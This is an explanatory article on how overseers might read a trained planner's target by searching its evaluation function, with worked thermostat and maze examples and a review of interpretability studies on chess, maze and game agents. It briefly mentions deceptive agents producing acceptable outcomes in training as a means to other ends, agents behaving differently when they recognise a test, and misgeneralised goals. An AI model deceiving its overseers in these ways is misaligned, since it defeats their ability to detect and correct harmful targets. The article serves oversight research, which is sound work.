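# Reading an agent's target from its evaluation function

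## What the method proposes and the terms it uses

An AI system that plans predicts the outcomes of several courses of action, scores each outcome, and takes the course with the best score. The scoring must favour some outcomes over others, so it carries information about the system's target. Can an overseer learn a trained planner's target by inspecting how it scores outcomes, before the planner acts?

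The overseer is the person or system that inspects an agent and can stop or retrain it. The target is the outcome, or set of outcomes, towards which the agent selects its actions. Knowing the target early matters most when it is bad, because the overseer can then step in before the agent brings it about. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which examines the internals of a network that plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban, expresses a similar hope that people who could identify a model's goal directly could watch for goal misgeneralisation. In this failure, a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there.

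### The parts of a planner

In the simplest description a planner has three parts. Its world model represents the state of the world and predicts what actions lead to. Its evaluation function maps predicted outcomes to scores. A selection rule turns the scores into a choice, usually by taking the plan with the highest one. Write s for the current state, m(s, p) for the outcome that the world model predicts if the agent follows plan p, and e for the evaluation function. Then:

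chosen plan = the p for which e(m(s, p)) is largest

In an old-fashioned chess program, a programmer wrote each part as separate code, and anyone can read that code to see how the program rates a position. Nobody writes the parts of a neural network, which consists of units that each multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, add a constant called a bias, and pass the sum through a simple function. The resulting values are the network's activations. If training has produced an evaluation function, some subset of the units and connections computes it, and that subnetwork is the evaluator. The distinction between the function and the evaluator matters because very different sets of weights can compute the same function.

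Many planners come out of reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts an agent so that it collects more reward. Reward is a number that the agent receives at each step of training. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Its value function describes longer-run prospects: Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the sum of rewards that the agent can expect from a given state under a given policy. The usual form includes a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

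V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Here R is the reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that starts in state s and first takes action a.

Actor-critic algorithms train two components together. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the value function. A subnetwork counts as the evaluator only if the agent uses its output to choose between plans. Developers often use a critic only during training, to make updates to the policy more reliable, and the finished agent can run without it. A critic that the agent never consults is not the evaluator, even if its predictions are accurate.

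### Why behaviour may not settle the target

An agent's reward and its behaviour in training may not reveal its target, and the standard explanation is mesa-optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A training algorithm is an optimiser. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, that network is called a mesa-optimiser. The network's own objective is the mesa-objective, and the objective that the training algorithm used to select it is the base objective. No programmer sets the mesa-objective. It only has to produce good scores on the training data, and several objectives may do that equally well. The paper gives the example of an agent rewarded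 for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so an observer could watch thousands of these mazes without learning which goal the agent pursues. A maze with a blue door and a red object would distinguish the two goals, but the overseer would have to suspect that colour matters before building it.

An agent's behaviour supports an inference to what Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioural objective, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes planning as taking an environment and a goal and producing a policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning takes the environment and the policy and produces the goal. But everything has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and one can always credit it with the objective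 of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm that runs inside it.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make the limit precise with a small medical example. A system chooses treatment 0 or treatment 1 to maximise an outcome Y, which also depends on a blood-pressure variable Z. The system could have learned either of two internal models, which agree on what each treatment does to Z and Y in the setting where people have observed it. The patients then take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Under one model, the average Y is now 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, while under the other it is 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. An observer cannot determine which model the system has learned from any amount of data from the original setting, and so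 cannot predict which treatment it will choose. More generally, they derive an inequality, computable from observed behaviour, that must hold before anyone can rule out a decision. It tends to hold when the new condition was already common in the old data, but an overseer needs the least help predicting the system in those cases.

This is a reason to look inside the system, but it also limits what an overseer can learn from the evaluation function. Both versions of the medical system have the same target, a high Y, and differ only in their world models. An overseer who had read the evaluation function perfectly would still not know which treatment the system would choose. To predict that, the overseer would also need to know the world model. Some researchers now study behaviour and internal evidence together. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness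 in Language Model Agents* (2026) pairs measurements of behaviour in a navigation task with attempts to extract the agent's picture of its surroundings, and its plans, from the activations.

### Why the information must be inside

The method rests on an argument by Paul Colognese, an alignment researcher. Only some of an agent's available actions lead to its target. To pick those actions, whatever mechanism selects them must use something that distinguishes them from the rest, which he calls internal target information. The agent uses this information to bring the target about, so it must be present beforehand. An overseer with access to the weights and activations could therefore, in principle, find it before then. The overseer has some advantages in the search, such as knowledge of the agent's architecture and a full record of what it has observed and done. Colognese leaves aside the separate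 problem of whether the overseer can judge a target correctly once it has found one.

The argument shows that the information exists but leaves open whether it has a compact form. A network might have learned several thousand reflexes, each of which happened to help in training. Together they could steer towards some outcome without any part of the network representing it, just as the bottle cap keeps water in without representing that aim. An overseer could study such a network for years and find the reflexes but no representation of the outcome.

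The argument is stronger for planners, because a planner's evaluation function is a definite place to look for its target. A planner does not know beforehand which plan will work, so it has to predict what each plan leads to and then use the evaluation function to pick out the good result.

### The thermostat

Colognese's easy case is not a planner at all. It is a thermostat that keeps a room at a fixed temperature T∗. If the room's temperature T is at or below T∗ the thermostat turns on a radiator, and otherwise it turns on the air conditioning. He builds it as a network with one input, two hidden units and two outputs. The hidden units use the ReLU function, which returns its input when that is positive and zero when it is not:

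h₁ = ReLU(T∗ − T)

h₂ = ReLU(T − T∗)

One output copies h₁ and represents the radiator, and the other copies h₂ and represents the air conditioning. The device with the larger output turns on, or the radiator if the outputs are equal. If T∗ = 20 and the room is at 17 degrees, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, so the radiator turns on. At 22 degrees, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so the air conditioning turns on.

The target can be read directly from the biases, which are 20 for the first unit and −20 for the second. If someone changes these to 25 and −25, the thermostat will hold the room at 25 degrees. Such a change is an intervention, in which the experimenter alters weights or activations and observes the effect on behaviour. It confirms that the biases control the target as well as match it.

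The biases equal the target only because the weights on T happen to be −1 and 1. If we multiply each hidden unit's incoming weight and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weight by 3, the biases become 60 and −60, but both outputs stay the same at every temperature. An overseer who took the bias for the target would report that the thermostat heats rooms to 60 degrees, when its target is still 20.

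Nothing about this is peculiar to thermostats. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, sets out the general result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units: every unit can have its own positive scaling factor, and the function that the network computes stays exactly the same. As a check Terin applied 200 random rescalings to a trained network. The average change in its output never exceeded about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error. Training does not single out one version either, so the stored numbers can drift while the function stays put. (The factor does have to be positive. Colognese allows any non-zero factor, and a negative one changes the output values, although in this thermostat the right output still wins if both units get the same factor.)

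Rescaling does not change the temperature at which the units switch on. This temperature is the size of the bias divided by the size of the incoming weight, and both 60/3 and 20/1 give 20 degrees. Colognese concludes that one should think of target information as encoded in a function from the agent's representation of the world to its outputs, not as a readable number stored somewhere. The overseer therefore needs to find the right function and see how it responds to different inputs, rather than look for a parameter that explicitly represents the target.

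### The procedure for planners

For an agent that plans, the function in question is the evaluation function, and the target should be whatever that function scores highest. Colognese's proposal comes down to this procedure:

1. Identify the evaluator, the subnetwork that computes the evaluation function.
2. Establish that its outputs are evaluations of outcomes, and not some other quantity that the network happens to compute.
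3. Gain control of its inputs, the world-model variables that describe a predicted outcome, so that the overseer can set them at will.
4. Search over those inputs for the maximiser, the input to which the function gives its highest output, and interpret it as a state of the world.

He illustrates the method with an imaginary maze planner small enough to check by hand. He also notes that controlling the same variables might let an overseer redirect the agent.

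The tools come from interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. A circuit is a set of network components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, so an evaluator is one kind of circuit. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the agent's distance from an exit using one layer's activations, that layer carries the information. But the network may not use that information, so probes alone cannot show that a subnetwork evaluates anything. Interventions can help test whether the network uses it. In an ablation, for instance, the researcher removes a component or sets it to a constant and checks whether the agent's behavior changes.

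Colognese also considers a shortcut, which is to train a probe on all of the agent's activations to predict the outcome the agent produces. The overseer could then study the probe, which ought to have learned a compact description of the target. The overseer wouldn't need to know beforehand where the world model or the evaluator is. But the probe learns from outcomes that have already happened. If a deceptive agent brings about acceptable outcomes during training as a means to something else, the probe will learn those outcomes rather than what the agent is ultimately after. Colognese acknowledges this, and says that without a trustworthy set of examples the overseer has to interpret the selection process itself.

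Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states. Part of their argument is that goals can be specified more or less finely. Winning a tennis match is one goal, and winning it in under a set number of minutes is another. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They argue that probing has the same problem, because it also assumes that someone can list and specify the candidate goals.

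An evaluation function would make this difficulty much smaller if the overseer had one, because the overseer could feed in the quick win and the slow win and compare their scores. Ambiguity would remain at the end of the procedure, when someone has to say in words what the maximiser, the highest-scoring state, is a state of. It would also remain at the start, because an overseer who is unsure whether a subnetwork is an evaluator cannot settle anything by looking at its scores.

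Colognese also thinks the hardest part is the first step, which is to detect the relevant structure in the network and work out that it is an evaluation function. His notes open with a warning that their quality is low. They had sat in his drafts for a while, and he posted them because some people had found the examples helpful in conversation. He also cautions that the lessons rely too heavily on the thermostat and the maze planner, both of which he analysed on paper but never implemented. Elsewhere he says he expects target information in an arbitrary neural network to be extremely hard to detect and interpret, and that his research could acceptably end in either a working method or a demonstration that the task is too difficult.

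## The whole procedure on a planner small enough to check by hand

Colognese's maze planner controls a mouse in a maze that also contains a yellow star and a red gem. It receives an image of the maze and must output a sequence of moves that takes the mouse to the star. It scores the predicted outcome of every sequence up to some maximum length and carries out the sequence that scores best.

The example is constructed rather than trained, so its results can be calculated by arithmetic from the formula for its evaluation function. This makes it useful for showing what the search returns when every earlier step has gone well, and what happens when one has not.

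### The evaluator

The evaluation function takes six numbers: the column and row of the mouse (mx, my), of the star (sx, sy) and of the gem (gx, gy). It ignores the last two:

V = −(|mx − sx| + |my − sy|)

The score is V = −(c + r), where c and r are the numbers of columns and rows separating the mouse from the star. The grid is 5×5 with no walls, and its columns and rows are numbered from 1 to 5, starting at the bottom left. If the mouse is at (1,1), the star at (2,3) and the gem at (4,2), then V = −(1 + 2) = −3. There are 84 plans of one, two or three moves. Three of them reach the star and score 0, each going right once and up twice in a different order. Going right three times leaves the mouse at (4,1), which scores −4. The planner picks one of the three plans that score 0.

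Colognese first considered the function 10 − εM, where M is the length of the shortest route through the maze and ε is a small positive number. He switched to V because a network can compute it more easily. Both functions are highest when the mouse is on the star, so a planner that considers long enough plans will reach the star with either.

A planner that looks only a few moves ahead may behave differently under the two functions. Suppose the mouse is at (1,1), the star is at (1,2), and a wall separates the bottom two rows everywhere except in column 5. The route to the star takes nine moves. A planner that looks three moves ahead and uses V finds no outcome better than the −1 it already has, so the mouse never sets off. Under the route-length function, three moves to the right shorten the remaining route from nine moves to six, so the mouse sets off. A search for the maximiser gives the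 same answer for both functions, because it ignores how they rank outcomes that fall short of the target.

Colognese did not write out the network, but four hidden units are enough. The absolute value of any number u equals ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). For example, when u = −3, the first term is 0 and the second is 3. Each of the two distances in V therefore needs a pair of units, and the output is minus the sum of all four. The table gives the weights, and every bias is zero.

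| Hidden unit | mx | my | sx | sy | gx | gy | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(mx − sx) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| h₂ = ReLU(sx − mx) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| h₃ = ReLU(my − sy) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| h₄ = ReLU(sy − my) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

An overseer could read the thermostat's target temperature from a bias, at least when the weights had a convenient scale. This network has no such number, because the star's position is an input supplied with each new maze. The weights only compare that position with the mouse's.

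Training can produce pairs of units like these. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a small network with six hidden units that learned to output the absolute values of three inputs. Apart from some rescaling of the weights, it learned one unit for the positive side of each input and one for the negative side. When the network had 100 inputs and only 40 hidden units, and most inputs were zero most of the time, single units helped compute several absolute values at once, so an overseer could no longer match each unit to one input.

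The hand-built evaluator is unrealistically clean, since 16 of its 24 input weights are zero. *InterpBench* (2024) raises the same concern about Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a network. Researchers like to test interpretability methods on such networks because they know the right answer in advance. But most of the weights and activations are zero and no unit mixes several quantities, so a method that works on them may still fail on a trained network. The maze planner can show whether the logic of the procedure holds, but not how hard the first step would be in practice.

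### Searching every input

The first three steps of the procedure require no work here, because we already know which subnetwork is the evaluator, that its output is a score, and what each input means. The remaining step is the search. On a 5×5 grid, an overseer can try every input, since six coordinates with five possible values each give only 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

The scores run from −8 to 0, and 625 inputs reach the maximum of 0. Looking at one coordinate at a time doesn't show what these inputs have in common, because each coordinate takes each of its five values in exactly 125 of them. Averaging them is misleading, because every coordinate averages 3, which would suggest that the agent's target is to have the mouse, the star and the gem together in the middle of the grid.

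The overseer finds the pattern by comparing coordinates with each other. In all 625 maximisers, mx equals sx and my equals sy, so the mouse and the star are on the same square. The mouse and the gem share a column in only 125 of them, the one in five expected by chance. The maximisers have nothing else in common, so the target is a relation between variables, not a particular square of the grid.

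A single maximiser can fit several targets, so an overseer may need to collect more than one. Suppose a search stops at the first maximiser it finds, with the mouse and star at (2,3) and the gem at (4,2). That input fits the target "the mouse is on the star", but it fits "the mouse is at (2,3)" and "the mouse is two columns to the left of the gem" equally well. A second maximiser with the objects elsewhere would rule out most of these alternatives.

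The gem can be on any of the 25 squares in a maximiser, which suggests that it is irrelevant. Strictly, this shows only that the gem makes no difference once the mouse has reached the star. A different function could penalise a nearby gem on the way there and still have the same 625 maximisers. To exclude that, the overseer has to hold the mouse and star still, move the gem over all 25 squares, and repeat this for each of the 625 placements of mouse and star. With V the score never changes. In this case the zeros in the gem's columns of the weight table give the same answer at a glance. (Trained agents may keep some trace of an irrelevant object. *High-level interpretability*, which describes probing experiments on maze networks, found about as much information on the gem's location in a network that seeks cheese as in an untrained one.)

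In any one maze, the star and gem stay put and only the mouse moves. If the overseer fixes the star at (2,3) and the gem at (4,2), 25 inputs remain, and the only maximiser has the mouse at (2,3). The overseer can therefore predict where the agent will go before it moves. This prediction relies on knowing what the agent can change. Swapping the positions of the mouse and the star doesn't change V, so if the mouse could move the star, bringing the star to itself would score just as well as going to the star.

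### What the search adds to observation

Now consider a rival evaluation function that favours one corner of the grid and takes no account of the star:

V′ = −(|mx − 5| + |my − 5|)

Suppose the star is at (5,5) in every training maze. Then V and V′ give every square the same score, and so have the same maximiser. Two planners that use them will make the same choices in every maze, provided they break ties the same way. Recording the evaluator's output during training would not distinguish V from V′ either, because the recorded numbers would be identical.

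The functions separate when the star moves to (2,3):

| Star | Mouse | V | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | (5,5) | 0 | 0 |
| (5,5) | (2,3) | −5 | −5 |
| (2,3) | (5,5) | −5 | 0 |
| (2,3) | (2,3) | 0 | −5 |

An exhaustive search finds the difference even if nobody thinks of this test. V′ also has 625 maximisers, but in all of them the mouse is at (5,5), while the star and the gem can be anywhere. The two sets share only the 25 inputs in which the mouse and star are both at (5,5). An overseer who searched with the star held at its training position would find only those 25 for either function and could not tell the functions apart.

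Trained agents do learn targets like the one in V′. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

That experiment also shows that an overseer who can choose the mazes can separate such targets by behaviour alone. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who knows the environment, sees what an optimal agent does in it, and wants to infer the agent's reward function. In one fixed environment, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. But if the observer can choose how actions lead from state to state, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward function as fully as behaviour ever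 allows.

Some ambiguity survives any number of such experiments. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change what an optimal agent does. Amin and Singh regard this as a matter of units. The same is true of an evaluation function, so 3V + 10 has the same 625 maximisers as V. A reward that is the same everywhere is a more awkward case, because any behaviour is optimal for it and so behaviour can never rule it out. An overseer with access to the evaluator could rule it out immediately, because a constant function would give all 15,625 inputs the same score.

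The main advantage of the search is that the agent doesn't have to act. To observe where the agent goes when the star is at (2,3), someone has to build that maze and let the agent run in it. This is easy and safe with a mouse, but riskier with an agent whose target might be harmful, and an agent that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. The search also doesn't require Amin and Singh's assumption that the agent acts optimally. This matters because a planner with a poor world model may miss the star even though its evaluation function still peaks there.

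### Reading a cost as a value

In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning usually maximises a value, while control theory, the engineering discipline that designs controllers for physical systems, usually minimises a cost and takes the zero-cost state as the target. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a dictionary of equivalent terms in the two fields, in which the value of a state is the opposite of its cost.

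A maze planner could use a cost just as well:

C = |mx − sx| + |my − sy|

A planner that picks the plan with the lowest C behaves exactly like one that picks the plan with the highest V. But an overseer who mistakes C for a value and searches for its maximum will find 8, which occurs when the mouse and the star are in opposite corners. There are four such arrangements and 25 places for the gem, so 100 inputs reach this maximum. The overseer would report that the agent wants to be as far from the star as possible, when it wants to be as close as possible.

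The error can occur with an ordinary planner. In the network above, the four hidden units add up to C, and the output weights of −1 turn that sum into V. If an overseer correctly finds the four units but draws the evaluator's boundary just before the output weights, they extract a cost from a planner that maximises a value.

The sign can't be reliably determined from the numbers alone. C runs from 0 to 8, but so does 8 + V, which is a good value function with its maximum in the right place. Behaviour alone can't determine the sign either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for the more general case in which an observer knows neither an agent's reward function nor how it plans. If a planning rule and a reward function R together produce some behaviour, then the reversed rule and −R produce the same behaviour.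 A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

An overseer who has found C only needs to learn whether the agent chooses high or low scores. They can find out by tracing C's output to the selection rule or by watching the mouse in one ordinary maze. If the mouse heads for the star, C falls along the way, so the agent chooses low scores.

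### Mislabelled and impossible inputs

An overseer may also have the right function and the right sign, but not know what the inputs stand for. The overseer would then learn from the search that the first input must equal the third, that the second must equal the fourth, and that the other two do not matter. There are 720 ways to assign the six coordinate labels to the six inputs, which give 45 different statements about the target, only one of them correct. The others include "the gem is on the star" and "the mouse and the star are both on the grid's diagonal".

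Confusing the mouse with the star leaves the statement unchanged, because V treats them alike, but confusing the mouse with the gem gives a target that the agent doesn't have. Similarly, if the network numbers its columns from the right and the overseer assumes they are numbered from the left, "the mouse is on the star" is still correct, but the overseer would get the wrong corner as the target of V′. The overseer can check the labels by moving the mouse one square in the input image and seeing which variables change.

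The last difficulty is that the evaluator accepts inputs that no maze could produce. Suppose nine of the 25 squares are walls and the gem never shares a square with the star. Then only 240 of V's 625 maximisers describe a possible outcome, since the mouse and star can share any of the 16 open squares, which leaves 15 for the gem. If the search isn't confined to the grid, it will also return a mouse and a star that are both at (40,40). These impossible maximisers don't change the conclusion about V, because the mouse and star coincide in them too.

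V′ is easier to misread. The mouse's column and row never exceed 5, so on the grid V′ equals mx + my − 10, which a network could compute without any hidden units. The two formulas agree on all 15,625 inputs, so no training data from 5×5 mazes could distinguish them. They differ only where the mouse's column or row exceeds 5. The original formula still peaks at (5,5), whereas the simpler one gives a mouse at (7,7) a score of 4 and keeps rising without limit. An overseer who ran an unrestricted search on the simpler formula would find no maximiser, and might conclude that the agent wants to travel up and to the right forever. A search restricted to positions that exist returns the corner. The overseer therefore has to know which inputs the world model can produce, and has to learn this from somewhere other than the evaluator.

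### Redirecting the planner

Colognese also suggests sending the agent to the gem by swapping the first-layer weights for the mouse's position with those for the gem's position, but this is a slip. The swap gives −(|gx − sx| + |gy − sy|), which depends only on the distance between the gem and the star, not on the mouse's position. With the gem at (4,2) and the star at (2,3), every plan scores −3, so the planner can't use the score to choose between them.

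Swapping the weights for the star and the gem does work. The function becomes −(|mx − gx| + |my − gy|), and a mouse that starts at (1,1) now scores −4 and can reach 0 by going to (4,2). Four weights become zero, and four others take over their old values. The world model doesn't change, so the agent still represents the star correctly, but the star's position no longer affects the score. The overseer can confirm the edit by running the search again, which now returns 625 inputs with the mouse on the gem.

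Trained networks are harder to redirect. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues changed one activation that tracked the cheese's location. The mouse often went to the place they had chosen, but sometimes the edit had no effect.

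## Deciding whether an agent has an evaluator to find

The maze planner has an evaluator because Colognese built one into it. An overseer inspecting a trained agent cannot assume the agent has one. Some agents choose every action using a component that developers trained to score outcomes. Others had such a component during training but no longer use it. Many never had such a component, so the overseer has to find out whether training produced an evaluator that nobody designed.

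### What the design tells the overseer

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has a labelled evaluator and uses it to choose moves. So does Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that follows the same approach. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela picks a move. The engine's network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game from a given position. A separate search program explores possible continuations. It visits a move more often if the policy head gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions with good predicted results, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

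The overseer of such an agent knows where the evaluator is and what its developers trained it to predict, so the procedure's first two steps are mostly done. AlphaZero also makes the third step easy, because its value head takes board positions that anyone can set up. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, is harder to inspect because it learns its own world model and searches over internal vectors that its training doesn't require to resemble a readable board. An overseer could find a vector that scores well and still not know what situation it describes.

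Even when an agent has a component labelled as its evaluator, other components also affect what it does. The policy head guides the search, so a short search may miss a move that leads to positions the value head would score highly.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward, usually train a critic that the finished agent does not use. Reading the agent's target from this critic is risky, even though the critic is easy to find and seems to have the right label. For example, researchers often run Leela's policy head without the search program, and then nothing uses the value head's output, although both heads read from the same main network. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the policy head plays the wrong move even though an intermediate layer favoured the right one. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head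 predicts a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy head chose. An overseer who treated the value head as the policy's evaluator would have mispredicted nearly all of these moves. The two heads usually agree more closely, since these puzzles are all failures of the policy head, which solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000, but the overseer most needs correct predictions in the exceptional cases.

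When an agent has no critic, or has an idle one, its policy may contain an evaluator or may be a large collection of reflexes. The overseer needs some evidence that the agent compares outcomes at all before searching for an evaluator.

### Signs that an agent compares outcomes

One sign that an agent has an evaluator is that it does better when it has more time to compute before it acts, as a network that plans in Sokoban does. Extra time should help an agent that works through alternatives more than it helps one that reacts by reflex.

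But more computation can also improve a judgement made without comparing outcomes. Sandmann and colleagues fed the activations from each of Leela's 15 layers straight into the policy head, a technique called the logit lens, and had the resulting players compete. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 before the first layer to 2,268 after the last. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured greedy captures, a later layer favoured a check, and only the final output gave the winning knight sacrifice. Most of that sequence looks like one rule of thumb replacing another, so the rise in strength alone doesn't establish that the network searches.

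Stronger evidence would be that the activations represent future states or actions, and that interfering with those representations changes what the agent does. This would show that the agent predicts, which every planner must do. But an agent could predict where its favourite move leads without comparing it with another move. The overseer therefore also wants evidence that the network represents at least two alternatives, and that the agent switches away from one when its prospects get worse.

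### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known early evidence of prediction. The researchers studied Leela's policy network without the search program. The network has about 109 million parameters and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so it is possible to examine what it stores about a particular square. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version does not, because these are more likely to require look-ahead. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

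Their main tool was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They altered each board slightly to change Leela's preferred move, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original board. Patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

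They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

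Together these results are good evidence that Leela predicts, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz studied this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), using 609 puzzles that offer an alternative line. Altering the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it compares them. But two separate pattern detectors that each promote their own move could have the same effect, so the result doesn't yet establish that anything scores the two outcomes.

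Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although the probe's accuracy was low at that distance. Probes detected some information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares where those replies land had no significant direct effect when the squares were distinct from the player's own. This is surprising because a planner would normally need to consider the reply to judge a line. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

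Sandmann and colleagues showed that look-ahead can find the right move without determining the network's output. In puzzles where the policy head abandoned a correct solution, a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. But the late layers shifted towards safer play, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles where it abandoned the solution. When the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

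One might call this preference for safety part of the network's evaluation, or something that overrides it. Either way, an overseer who found a scoring circuit inside the look-ahead would still have to check how much it influences the final move. None of these studies identifies such a circuit. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents a newer network design that made Leela stronger, describes its interpretability results as preliminary and calls for deeper analysis of how attention supports planning and evaluation.

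### Agents that fit the premise badly

The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied seems to have more than one target. It is one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese in the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes, to the top right corner in others, and occasionally to neither. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner at a particular square, and tried to predict its choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the decision square to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. Their predictions were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so the choice depends on the maze in a partly predictable way.

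The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. This suggests that the mouse responds to cheese that looks close, even if a wall makes the route long. The network could still have an evaluator, because Colognese's V also ignores walls, and a short-sighted planner that used V could have the same bias. A single evaluator that gave points for both the cheese and the corner could also make a mouse appear to have two goals.

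Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer of the network, that track the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, and the network uses it.

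However, these channels represent a location rather than a score. They resemble sx and sy, the inputs that give the star's position in the hand-built planner. The researchers did not find a component that compares outcomes. They also did not find everything that tracks the cheese, since moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels.

*Searching for Goals* describes an agent that fits the premise even less well. The agent has about 5 million parameters and plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. It was trained for a billion steps with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Linear probes trained on its activations accurately predicted which of several goals it was pursuing, but probes that saw only the raw game observation were just as accurate. The activations therefore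 gave no sign of a goal beyond what could be inferred from the state of the game. Using the probes' directions to alter the activations also didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

Changing the weights had more effect. The author trained copies of the agent further under new rewards, such as one only for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. These weights might score actions against a goal. The author thinks it more likely that they strengthen "goal-conditioned reflexes", which link a situation directly to an action without any long-term planning, but calls the evidence inconclusive. The transplants also can't show that the original agent contained an evaluator, because the extra training may have written the new behaviour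 into those weights. If the agent does work by reflex, it has no evaluator whose maximiser we could search for.

### Language models that take their target from the prompt

A language model acting as an agent raises another difficulty, because its target may come from its instructions. With the same weights, it can book a flight in one conversation and fix a program in the next. The hand-built maze planner's target also depends partly on its input, which sets the star's position, but the relation "the mouse is on the star" stays fixed. In a language model, that relation can change too. If the model has an evaluator, that evaluator may score outcomes against the description in the prompt, so an overseer who finds the highest-scoring outcome under one prompt has learned the target for that prompt only.

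The prompt may not be the only source of the target, either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by the Project Telos team, tests this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt contains a text grid and an instruction to reach the cell marked G in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid.

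On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responds to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

The researchers then added a key. When it opened a door that blocked the way to G, the model fetched the key and reached G every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, where one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and that the instructions don't fully suppress this association. An overseer who read the target from the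 prompt would have missed the model's tendency to pick up the key.

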